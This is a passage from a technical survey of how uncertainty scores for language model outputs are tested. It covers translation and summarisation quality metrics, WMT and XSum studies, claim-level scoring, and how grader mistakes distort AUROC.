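Translations of real WMT sentences are harder to group, because the sentences have about thirty tokens and two translations must entail each other in every detail. If one has "proposal" and another "plan", or one drops an adverb, the entailment model may put them in different groups. Ten good translations could then form ten groups and get the maximum uncertainty score of 2.30.

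Sequence probability ranks the reversed translation second, ahead of two good ones, and perplexity gives the same order. Both scores favour common wording. Even the most probable translation has an MSP score of 0.86.

### BLEU, COMET and MQM

To test an uncertainty score on translations, researchers need a quality grade for each one. BLEU, the oldest of the usual measures, calculates the share of the output's single words that appear in the reference translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

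Let the first translation above be the reference, and stop at word pairs to keep the sums short. The reversed translation has five words, four of which match, and four word pairs, two of which match:

BLEU = exp(1 − 7/5) × √(4/5 × 2/4) = 0.67 × 0.63 = 0.42

The translation that starts with "The proposal" also gets 0.42, and the one with "didn't turn down" gets only 0.27. BLEU measures overlap with the reference's wording, so a bad translation that happens to share that wording can score higher than a good one that doesn't.

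COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source, the translation and the reference. A translation can get credit for a synonym, and it scores higher if it resembles translations that earlier raters liked. Lavie and colleagues use a version trained on ratings from the WMT tasks of 2017 to 2019 and on another collection of rated translations. Its training data therefore probably includes ratings of other systems' translations of the WMT19 sentences that uncertainty researchers use as a test set. CometKiwi is a related model that works without the reference, so it is a quality estimator.

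In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), human annotators mark each error in a translation and classify its type and severity. A minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so the reversed translation would get −5 and the three good ones 0. Any translation without errors gets the top score, whatever its wording. However, five minor errors lower the score as much as one major error, and a long text has more room for errors than a short one.

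For most language pairs in 2025, WMT used a quicker method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error and its severity but not its type, then rate the whole translation on a scale where 0% means broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect.

### How much good translations vary

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues studied systems that translated English into French and German, mainly on WMT14 data. They asked ten translators to translate each of 500 test sentences, to compare the variation in wording among a model's outputs with that among the human translations.

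The French system produced good translations. Three professional translators compared its output with the reference without knowing which was which, and they preferred the system 46% of the time and the reference 42%. For German, they preferred the reference 80% of the time. Yet the French system spread its probability over so many translations that 10,000 samples per sentence covered only 25% of it on average. Beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial translations at each step, covered 15% with five translations.

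The extra references also raised the French system's BLEU scores. Its top translations averaged 41 out of 100 against the usual single reference, but 70 when Ott and colleagues compared each one with the most similar of the ten new references. The translations were the same, so much of what looked like poor quality was only a difference in wording.

In one case, a French translation began with "Ce choix" where the reference had "Cette élection". The wording was valid, but "choix" is masculine and "élection" is feminine, so later words took different endings and didn't match the reference either.

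Human translations also vary, but less than the model's samples do. In French, two human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, compared with 28.6 for two samples from the model. In German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. Some of the disagreement among samples therefore reflects acceptable alternative translations, and some comes from the model giving too much probability to unlikely wordings.

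Ott and colleagues also checked an unusual form of calibration. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of 200 translations from beam search and found that the total closely matched how often the reference was among the 200. The total was therefore a good estimate of how likely a translator was to write one of those exact sentences. These probabilities don't measure whether a translation is good, so it is a mistake to read a sequence probability of 0.14 as a 14% chance of being right.

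The study also found that the model could be confidently wrong when it copied the source instead of translating it. In 1% to 2% of the training examples, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source. The model rarely began to copy, but after about three copied words it continued with near certainty. A copied English sentence therefore had a very high probability and an extremely low BLEU score. Lavie and colleagues report that current systems still sometimes answer in the wrong language. A language detector can catch this with little compute before any uncertainty score is applied.

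### Testing uncertainty against human ratings

Fomicheva and colleagues avoided BLEU's problems by using human ratings they had collected. Three professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100, and a second group of three also rated the test sentences. The researchers trained their own translation systems on 24 million sentence pairs for English–German but only about 600,000 for Nepali–English and Sinhala–English.

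Their simplest score was the average log-probability per token. They then tried to improve it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but here it stayed on during translation, so 30 runs acted like 30 slightly different models. One score averaged the log-probability of the original translation over these runs. For another, each run produced its own translation, and the score measured how similar their wording was.

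The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair. The last column is for a quality estimator trained on 7,000 rated translations.

| Language pair | Average rating | Middle half of ratings | Log-probability | Log-probability with dropout | Similarity of dropout translations | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 69 | 50–92 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
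| Estonian–English | 64 | 41–89 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Nepali–English | 38 | 23–49 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sinhala–English | 51 | 26–78 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| English–Chinese | 67 | 59–79 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| English–German | 85 | 81–93 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The system's own uncertainty did about as well as the trained estimator for most language pairs, which was surprising at the time. Comparing the wording of samples worked better than the invented example about the minister would suggest, because these older systems often broke down completely, whereas the samples in that example differ only in style and one "not". An Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika came out as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri", and with dropout, "candle" changed to "penny" or "carpenter". For a sentence the system could translate,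 the biggest change was from "split" to "gap".

All the methods did badly on English–German, including the trained estimator. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation in quality, since most of the translations were good. Individual raters differed by 14 points on average when rating the same English–German translation, while the middle half of the ratings covered only 12 points. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this noise, but the remaining differences in quality are small and hard to predict. The same problem affects any strong system on an easy test set.

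Average log-probability can also miss large differences in quality. Two Estonian–English translations had averages of −0.50 and −0.48 but were rated 62 and 1. In the second, near-certain function words offset very unlikely content words in the average.

Translation quality and uncertainty estimates did not always improve together. On 400 Estonian sentences, random sampling lowered the average rating from 59 to 42 compared with beam search, but it raised the correlation between log-probability and rating from 0.48 to 0.53. Longer training left quality about the same and weakened the correlation. Only averaging the predictions of four separately trained models improved both, raising the average rating to 61 and the correlation to 0.54.

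### Poor translations and unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales took the idea of several models further. For each language pair they trained an ensemble of ten models that differed only in their random starting values, and used it to measure epistemic uncertainty, which they call knowledge uncertainty:

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of each model's prediction

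Suppose two models predict the next word after "The minister". If both give "did" and "didn't" a probability of 0.5 each, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each model's own prediction. The difference, which is the knowledge uncertainty, is zero because both models give the two words the same probabilities. If one model instead gives "accepted" a probability of 1 and the other gives "rejected" a probability of 1, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 0.69, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so all 0.69 is knowledge uncertainty.

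In principle this is what translation needs, because it removes the uncertainty that comes from having several good wordings. It was not the best way to find poor translations, however. Malinin and Gales ranked the WMT14 translations by each score and measured the PRR with BLEU as the grade:

| Score | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the translation | 0.46 | 0.39 |
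| Average entropy over all possible next tokens | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Best measure of disagreement among the models | 0.29 | 0.32 |

(They replaced rejected translations with references instead of dropping them, so these are PRRs of the type with a sloping random line and aren't comparable with the flat-line values in most recent papers.)

The plain log-probability did best because it measures the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Token entropy also depends on the words it could have written instead, and in translation many of those are also acceptable. The gap between the two scores was much smaller in speech recognition, where only one transcript is correct. Grading against a single reference may also have favoured log-probability, since common wording is more likely to match the reference.

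Disagreement among the models was far more useful for detecting inputs the system couldn't handle. Malinin and Gales gave the English–German ensemble some French sentences and tested whether they got higher uncertainty than ordinary English ones. The AUROC was 0.22 for log-probability and 0.80 for the best measure of disagreement. With German sentences, the scores were 0.35 and 0.89. Log-probability tended to rank the French and German sentences as less uncertain than the English ones because the system copied them and gave the copies high probability, the same fault that Ott and colleagues had found.

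### Do the old test sets still work?

Systems have improved greatly since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was the best system at WMT25 and won in 14 language pairs. The human reference was in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs, and annotators ranked at least one system above it in the other nine. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably even better.

The 2014 and 2019 test sets are unlikely to separate strong systems well. A 2018 system could already match the reference on English–French news, and Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on WMT25 "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For several types of text in the WMT25 test, they kept the documents rated hardest by a model that predicts difficulty from the source alone. They also moved from single sentences to passages of about 100 words. The old test sets have been public for years, so a recent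 model may also have seen the references in training.

An uncertainty test is likely to give a result like the English–German row in the ratings table. Most translations are good, the grades differ mainly because of wording, and even a useful score has a low PRR. Small models make more real errors, as do strong models on less common languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced up to 20 language pairs, including English into Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

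Automatic grades have also become less reliable for the best systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair at WMT25, but human annotators placed it considerably lower. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among candidate translations. Tests of uncertainty estimates have a similar weakness. If CometKiwi supplies the uncertainty score and COMET the grade, the two may agree partly because they were trained on the same ratings. Human ratings, or at least a different type of grader, would make the test fairer.

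### Trained estimators and the model's own uncertainty

WMT25 compared trained estimators with token probabilities. One entry, UvA-MT, uses the average token likelihood from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, after a calibration step that relates likelihood to estimated quality without human ratings. The table shows how often UvA-MT and other methods that don't use a reference ordered two translations of the same passage as a human annotator did. The test in the last column had no references.

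| Method | Basis of the score | 14 language pairs | English–Italian and English–Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted language model | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| MetricX-25-QE | model trained on human ratings | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CometKiwi | older model trained on human ratings | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| UvA-MT | average token likelihood | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Sentinel-cand | trained model that sees only the translation | 0.49 | 0.49 |
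| Sentinel-src | trained model that sees only the source | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Likelihood did worse than the newer estimators, and slightly worse than a model that isn't given the source text and so can't check whether the translation is faithful. The differences are modest, and all the methods had trouble with these long, difficult passages. BLEU, which does use the reference, reached 0.54 on the 14 pairs. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that simple metrics did so well and could not fully explain why.

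This is consistent with the good results for log-probability in 2020, because the two tests measure different abilities. In the WMT25 comparison, a method has to choose between different systems' translations of the same passage. In selective prediction, it has to compare one system's translations of different passages, so recognising a hard passage helps. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so in the WMT25 comparison it can only be right about ties. But the organisers also used it to find difficult documents, so it might do well at selective prediction.

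Anyone who tests an uncertainty method on translation should therefore compare it with a trained quality estimator and a model that sees only the source, as well as with MSP. A method that can't beat the source-only model may only be detecting hard sentences. Small open estimators may be enough, since the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the October 2026 findings on this task with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

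Human ratings are also easier to get than they were in 2020. WMT25 includes open-weight systems, and its organisers released the translations and ratings. A researcher can run a professionally rated translation back through the model that produced it, with the same prompt, and compute MSP and perplexity from the token probabilities. Sample-diversity methods need new samples, but they can use the same ratings as long as the uncertainty score refers to the rated translation.

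## XSum and other summarisation tests

XSum is a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary. Good translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording, but good summaries of an article can also include different facts. A model's summary may get a low grade on XSum only because it includes different facts from the journalist's summary.

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset designed to stop programs from doing well by copying sentences. BBC articles often open with a sentence that sums up the story. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata collected articles from 2010 to 2017 and used this sentence as the reference summary. The input is the rest of the article, which averages 431 words. The references average 23 words, and about 36% of their words don't appear in the input, compared with 17% for summaries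 of CNN articles.

Some of these new words are synonyms, but others add facts. A journalist who names the town or the year in the opening sentence doesn't need to repeat it later, so removing that sentence from the model's input also removes the fact. For example, one reference mentions the "2016 London mayoral election", but the article below it never gives the year.

For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), three annotators compared 500 XSum reference summaries with their articles and marked any words that the article didn't support. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three agreed on at least one unsupported word. The unsupported details are presumably true, since the journalist knew the story, but a model can only guess them.

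### When an invented detail gets the better grade

Suppose a model has to summarise this invented article:

"The fire started in the kitchen of the Harbour Café at about 06:00 on Tuesday and destroyed most of the ground floor. Nobody was hurt. The owner, Ann Reid, said she hoped to reopen by the summer."

The opening sentence, which now serves as the reference, was "A café in Whitby has been badly damaged by a fire". ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest sequence of words shared by the two texts (gaps allowed), divided by the total number of words in both.

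| Summary | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L | Supported by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire destroyed most of the ground floor of the Harbour Café | 2 words | 4/23 = 0.17 | fully |
| A café in Cornwall has been badly damaged by a fire | 10 words | 20/22 = 0.91 | all but "in Cornwall" |

The second summary puts the café in the wrong county but gets a much higher ROUGE-L grade. An uncertainty score that correctly ranks this summary as riskier has a PRR on the pair of 1 when the grade is faithfulness and −1 when it is ROUGE-L.

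Real outputs show the same problem. The article about the mayoral election reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination. One model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the party, the first name and the event wrong. Its ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared words in any order, was 45.7 out of 100. A sentence about the rival candidates, copied from the article, scored 34.1.

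Across the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had rated, ROUGE-1 correlated with faithfulness at only 0.20, and ROUGE-L at 0.16. An entailment model that compared the summary with the article reached 0.43.

AlignScore is a more recent grader of this kind. It splits one text into chunks and the other into sentences, scores each sentence by the chunk that best supports it, and averages the scores. Checking the summary against the article measures faithfulness, and "Cornwall" would lower the score. If the summary is checked against the reference instead, "Harbour Café" would also lower the score, because the reference doesn't give the name.

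Training on XSum also teaches models to add details. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, 73% to 79% of the summaries from four such models contained unsupported words. The figure for the best model was 73.1%, and annotators could confirm the facts in only about one in nine of those summaries.

The later study *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) assessed individual people, places, dates and numbers instead of whole summaries. It checked 2,838 of them in summaries by BART, a stronger model trained on XSum. The article supported 68%. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, such as the first name "Jean-Claude" where the article had only "Mr Juncker", and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. A reader may welcome "Jean-Claude", but an editor who needs every word traceable to the article would count it as an error.

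A chatbot that has never learned the BBC's style may leave such details out. Its summary would then be more faithful than the reference but get a low ROUGE score.

### Four ways to be a bad summary

Evaluators often grade summaries on four dimensions. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Text Summarization?*, define them roughly as follows:

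- Relevance: the summary contains only the important information from the article.
- Consistency: its facts agree with the article (the same idea as faithfulness).
- Coherence: its sentences fit together.
- Fluency: each sentence is well written.

A summary can fail on one of these and do well on the others. "The owner of the Harbour Café is Ann Reid" is consistent and fluent but leaves out the news. The Cornwall summary is relevant and fluent but inconsistent.

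This limits what any single uncertainty score can do. If consistency and relevance vary independently, a score that ranks summaries perfectly by consistency ranks them at random by relevance, so its expected PRR for relevance is 0. When k grades are uncorrelated, the squares of a score's correlations with them add up to at most 1, so a score that tracks them all equally well has a correlation of at most 1/√k with each. That is 0.71 for two dimensions and 0.50 for four. Real dimensions overlap somewhat, so the true limit is higher, but an average over all four still doesn't show which kind of failure a score detects.

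### Ren and colleagues: unfamiliar texts

Three studies from 2022 to 2024 tested uncertainty scores on summaries. The models they used are now old, but the problems in these studies have more to do with grading than with the models.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSum and then gave it other kinds of text. It sometimes failed badly, and for some CNN articles its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

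They first tested whether a score could recognise unfamiliar texts. Perplexity was unreliable, so they used the model's hidden states instead. They averaged these over the tokens of the output to get one vector w, and measured how far w lay from the vectors for XSum's reference summaries:

distance = (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

Here μ is the average of the XSum vectors and Σ describes how they spread around it. The relative distance is this distance minus the same distance measured from summaries of general web pages. It is high when an output resembles web text more than it resembles XSum.

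The AUROC columns show how well each score separated the dataset from XSum. The last two columns show the quality of the summaries. For the human ratings, three people rated each of 100 summaries per dataset from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the median by 5.

| Dataset | Texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, relative distance | ROUGE-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news | – | – | 0.47 | 0.70 |
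| CNN/DailyMail | other news | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Reddit TIFU | personal stories | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| SAMSum | chat conversations | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

ROUGE-1 is half as high on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum, but the human rating is only slightly lower. The CNN/DailyMail references have several sentences, so a good one-sentence summary can't match many of their words. ROUGE-1 is also lower on Reddit than on SAMSum, although people preferred the Reddit summaries.

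Ren and colleagues then tested selective generation, which is selective prediction applied to generated text. They compared each score with the human ratings using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is the share of output pairs that have the same order under the score and the human ratings, minus the share that have the opposite order.

| Score | XSum only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
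| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Perplexity and distance combined | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Entailment by the article | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Relative distance is almost useless within XSum but very useful once the datasets are mixed. It mostly detects which dataset a text comes from, which helps because the model is worse on some datasets than on others. That would help an app that receives varied texts, but not one that summarises only BBC news. The entailment model's lead on XSum is too small to rely on, since τ has a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 summaries.

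### Zablotskaia and colleagues: calibration against exact matches

In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) compared seven versions of Google's T5 model on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit TIFU. One was an ordinary T5. For the others, they averaged several predictions, changed the last layer so that it reacts to unfamiliar inputs, or did both. For every version, they used the average log-probability per token to decide which summaries to reject.

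The best combination, ten models with the changed last layer, raised ROUGE-1 on XSum from 40.8 to 42.1. Averaging several models improved selective generation on XSum and Reddit, but not on CNN/DailyMail, where a single model already did well.

Their calibration results are harder to use because the formula counts a summary as right only if it is identical to the reference. Hardly any summary of twenty-odd words is, and the probability of any exact summary is also close to zero, so accuracy and confidence are nearly equal. The ordinary T5's ECE of 0.0027 on XSum therefore looks nearly perfect, but a constant confidence of zero would do about as well.

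This ECE has little to do with quality. In the same study, averaging ten predictions with dropout lowered the ECE on all three datasets but also lowered ROUGE-1 on all three. The mean squared error against a quality grade would be a more useful test.

### He and colleagues: 31 ways to grade

He and colleagues studied how much the rating of an uncertainty method depends on the measure used to score the summaries. They tested 14 methods on XSum and a collection of emails, with summaries from BART, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and calculated the PRR with up to 31 quality measures.

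The table shows part of the XSum results. UniEval is a model that grades each dimension by answering a yes-or-no question about the summary. SummaC checks the summary against the article sentence by sentence.

| Grader | Dimension | MSP, BART | MSP, Llama 2 | P(True), Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | relevance | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| UniEval | relevance | −0.15 | 0.45 | −0.81 |
| UniEval | consistency | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
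| SummaC | consistency | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| UniEval | coherence | 0.65 | 0.72 | −1.10 |
| UniEval | fluency | 0.03 | 0.37 | −0.59 |

For BART, MSP is either worse than random rejection or very good, depending on the grader. Results differ even between graders of the same dimension. UniEval and SummaC both grade consistency, but MSP's PRR is 0.72 with UniEval and 0.08 with SummaC. The coherence row is also suspicious, because an XSum-style summary has only one sentence. UniEval's coherence score must therefore reflect something other than how well sentences fit together.

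The −1.10 is also outside the range that the paper's formula allows. The formula adds up the quality lost among the accepted outputs, which corresponds to the PRR with a sloping random line. That version can't go below −1, because the worst possible order is as far below random as the perfect order is above it. The program probably calculated something different from the printed formula, so these values are safer to compare with each other than with PRRs from other papers.

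He and colleagues also used 100 summaries of dialogues in which people had marked seven types of factual error, such as contradictions and opinions stated as fact. None of the four sample-diversity methods they tested had a positive PRR for all seven types. Similarity in wording between samples came closest, with six positive values and an average of 0.21, while the other three methods had negative averages. In 100 summaries, a rare type of error may occur only a few times, so the individual values are very noisy.

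Another reason for caution about the sample-diversity results is that He et al. set the sampling temperature to 0 to limit variation in the outputs. If they also did this for the repeated samples, GPT-3.5's samples would have been nearly identical, which would explain why all four methods had average PRRs within 0.03 of zero on XSum.

He et al. recommend using several quality measures that don't correlate with each other. This reduces the risk that an uncertainty estimate scores well only because of the measure chosen, but for someone mainly worried about invented facts, one trustworthy measure of consistency still matters more than thirty others.

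### Scoring claim by claim

A claim-level method gives an uncertainty score to each claim in a summary, rather than one score to the whole summary. The Cornwall summary contains three claims: a café had a fire, the fire badly damaged it, and the café is in Cornwall. If their uncertainty scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, an app can remove "in Cornwall" and keep the rest.

Averaging the scores over claims would lose much of this benefit. A summary with nine claims scored 0.1 and one scored 0.8 averages 0.17, which is lower than the 0.20 of a summary whose claims all score 0.2. The highest score is a better warning when a single invented fact can do harm.

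Cao and colleagues built an early version for names, dates and numbers. They compared each item's probability under a model given only the rest of the summary with its probability under a model also given the article. If the article hardly raises the probability of "Cornwall", the article probably contains no evidence for it. A classifier trained on labelled examples used both probabilities, along with whether the item appears in the article. It correctly judged whether an item was factual 91% of the time, compared with 81% for checking only whether the item appears. For detecting unsupported items, true or false, the simple check was just as good, at 93%. However, Cao and colleagues had left out facts that the summary attached to the wrong person or event, which this check would miss.

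*IUQ* (2026) extends claim-level scoring to long answers written from the model's own knowledge. It asks the model questions about each claim without showing it the original answer, then has the model estimate how far the new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The score for a claim c is

F(c) = 1 − average contradiction over the questions about c

If four questions produce contradictions of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, then F is 0.625. This can expose details the model made up to fit the rest of its answer. But *IUQ* defines "faithfulness" as agreement with the model's own knowledge, so a misconception the model repeats every time gets a perfect score. To use the method on summaries, a researcher would have to supply the article when asking the questions.

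Claim-level scoring solves part of the problem, because a single claim is much easier to mark as supported or unsupported than a whole summary, and the grade no longer depends on the wording of a noisy reference. However, the grade now depends on how a program extracts the claims. If the program splits the Cornwall summary into three claims, two of them are supported, but if it treats the summary as one claim, that claim is not fully supported. A program can also miss a claim or remove the context that made it true. The extracted claims don't cover facts that the summary left out, so relevance still needs a separate test.

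The evidence is also narrow. Müller and colleagues point out that researchers have tested several recent methods, including one that scores individual claims, mainly on simple tasks such as generating biographical facts. In their own tests on long scientific answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was the share of sampled responses that reached the same final answer. Summaries have no final answer to compare, so this result doesn't carry over to them.

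### Before using a summarisation test

1. Decide which failure matters. For invented facts, grade consistency; for missing news, grade relevance. Report each dimension separately.

2. Choose the text that the grader compares the summary with. Use the article for consistency. For relevance, use references that someone wrote from the same text the model sees. If only XSum's own references are available, read 50 of them beside their articles and report how many contain facts that the article lacks.

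3. Test the grader on summaries that people have labelled. The labels from Maynez and colleagues still serve this purpose. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, includes 1,250 of these examples as a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. A grader that does poorly on them shouldn't judge an uncertainty score on XSum.

4. Check that the grades vary enough to rank anything. Have two people grade the same 100 summaries independently and calculate the correlation r between their grades. If their errors are independent, no uncertainty score can be expected to have a correlation above √r with one person's grades. With r = 0.25, even a perfect score would reach only 0.5. Also compare the average grade of the best half with the overall average. If they are almost equal, rejecting half the summaries can't help much, and either a harder set of articles or a weaker model is necessary.

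5. Give results for each dataset before pooling them, so that a score can't do well just by telling news from chat.

6. For claim-level scores, use the same extracted claims for every method and check 50 summaries by hand for missing or distorted claims. For the bootstrap, resample whole summaries, as with CoQA's conversations.

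## Deciding which outputs count as correct

AUROC and the other measures assume that the correctness function labels every output correctly, but automatic correctness functions mislabel some outputs. Some of these errors make every uncertainty method look worse than it is, and others make the wrong method rank first.

### Grading one answer six ways

Suppose a model answers the TriviaQA question "Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*?" with "The British author Jack Higgins wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed." The only reference is "Jack Higgins". The table shows the grades for this answer and for a short wrong one, "Jack London". The two embedding similarities are invented, and we assume that the judge in the last row makes no mistakes.

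| Correctness function | What it compares | Long right answer | "Jack London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the whole text, ignoring capitals | wrong | wrong |
| ROUGE-L | shared words in order, relative to the length of both texts | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall | share of the reference's words that appear in order | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | shared sequences of one to four words | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning | 0.70 | 0.65 |
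| LLM judge | the two answers, in the context of the question | right | wrong |

The long, correct answer shares two words with the reference, and the two texts have 14 words in total, so its ROUGE-L is 4/14, or about 0.29. The wrong answer, "Jack London", shares only one word but scores higher because it is so short. Any ROUGE-L threshold that accepts the correct answer therefore also accepts the wrong one. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) lists studies with ROUGE thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the long answer fails at all three.

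ROUGE-L recall avoids this problem because it does not depend on the length of the model's answer. However, the answer "Ken Follett, Jack London or Jack Higgins" would also get the maximum score.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used BLEU program returns zero whenever either text has fewer than four words, which is why the BLEU grades are zero. Even the answer "Jack Higgins" would score zero.

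Embedding similarity can recognise a synonym, as COMET does for translations, but it also needs a threshold. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues tried 0.4 and 0.9 for one such measure. With the invented similarities, a threshold of 0.4 accepts both answers and 0.9 rejects both.

An LLM judge usually needs no threshold, but its judgments depend on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. This suits a question with one answer, but not a task with many good outputs. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on COLLIE, where the text must meet exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words. Two texts can both meet the requirements and have nothing else in common. Only the largest judges gave rankings of uncertainty methods that resembled those from an exact check of the requirements, and only when the prompt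 presented the reference as an example.

LLM judges still agree with people more often than word overlap does. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares an LLM judge and ROUGE with human marks on 200 of Mistral's answers to Google search questions. With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE was usually right when it marked an answer wrong, but it also marked many wrong answers as correct. The LLM judge identified many more of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so it can't show how often either grader errs on ordinary answers.

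### Random mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5

Suppose the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of outputs marked right that really are right, and b the share of outputs marked wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares one output marked right with one marked wrong, which leaves three possibilities:

- Both marks are correct, with probability ab. The output marked right has the lower uncertainty with probability A.
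- Both marks are mistaken, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The output marked right is really the wrong one, so it has the lower uncertainty with probability 1 − A.
- Only one mark is correct. The outputs are then both right or both wrong, and either is equally likely to have the lower uncertainty.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

Suppose half of 2,000 outputs are right and a grader flips 10% of its marks at random. It then marks 1,000 outputs right and 1,000 wrong, and 900 marks in each group are correct, so a and b are both 0.9. A true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74.

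The damage is much greater if only 10% of the outputs are wrong. The grader marks 180 of the 1,800 right outputs as wrong and 20 of the 200 wrong outputs as right, so half of the 360 outputs it marks as wrong are right. With a at 0.99 and b at 0.50, the measured AUROC is only 0.65.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for flips with probability p:

measured AUROC = A × (1 − 2p) + p

The formula gives 0.74 in both cases because it assumes right and wrong outputs are equally common. The assumption appears in the appendix with the derivation, but not beside the formula in the main text. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a version that works for any balance. They call a and b the true positive and true negative rates, which usually mean the share of right outputs marked right and the share of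 wrong outputs marked wrong. In the unbalanced example, both of those usual rates are 0.9, and putting them into the formula would give 0.74 again.

The direction of the mistakes also matters. The table assumes a true AUROC of 0.80 and 2,000 outputs.

| Wrong outputs | Grader's mistakes | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | flips 10% of all marks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 10% | flips 10% of all marks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
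| 10% | marks 10% of right outputs wrong | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 10% | marks 10% of wrong outputs right | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When a model is accurate, nearly all the distortion from grading mistakes comes from marking correct outputs as wrong. Most outputs are correct, so if a strict grader rejects even a small share of them, these false errors can outnumber the real ones.

Random grading mistakes don't change the expected order of the methods as long as the grader accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, but they make the order harder to see. When 10% of outputs are wrong and the grader flips 10% of its marks, a true AUROC lead of 0.04 shrinks to 0.02, which is about the standard error of each AUROC.

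### Mistakes that favour one method

A grader's mistakes can also depend on something that affects the uncertainty score, such as the length of the answer. Imagine six answers. Two are short and right, two are long and right, one is short and wrong, and one is long and wrong. The grader marks both long right answers wrong, as ROUGE-L could do to the sentence about Jack Higgins.

We can compare answer length, used as an uncertainty score, with a perfect score that is 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one.

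| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | AUROC with this grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The grader accepts only the two short right answers. Answer length assigns each of them lower uncertainty than the three long answers and ties it with the short wrong one. Counting the tie as half, length gets 3.5 out of 4. The perfect uncertainty score gets only 3 out of 4 because it gives the long right answers the same low uncertainty as the short ones. A larger test set would make this false result more precise without correcting it.

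Santilli and colleagues found this kind of bias in practice when they compared eight uncertainty methods. They used seven correctness functions, four models with about 7 billion parameters each, and four question answering datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. SQuAD supplies a passage with each question, and NQ-Open is a closed-book version of Natural Questions. The models had to answer in a brief but complete sentence, so their answers were often much longer than the references.

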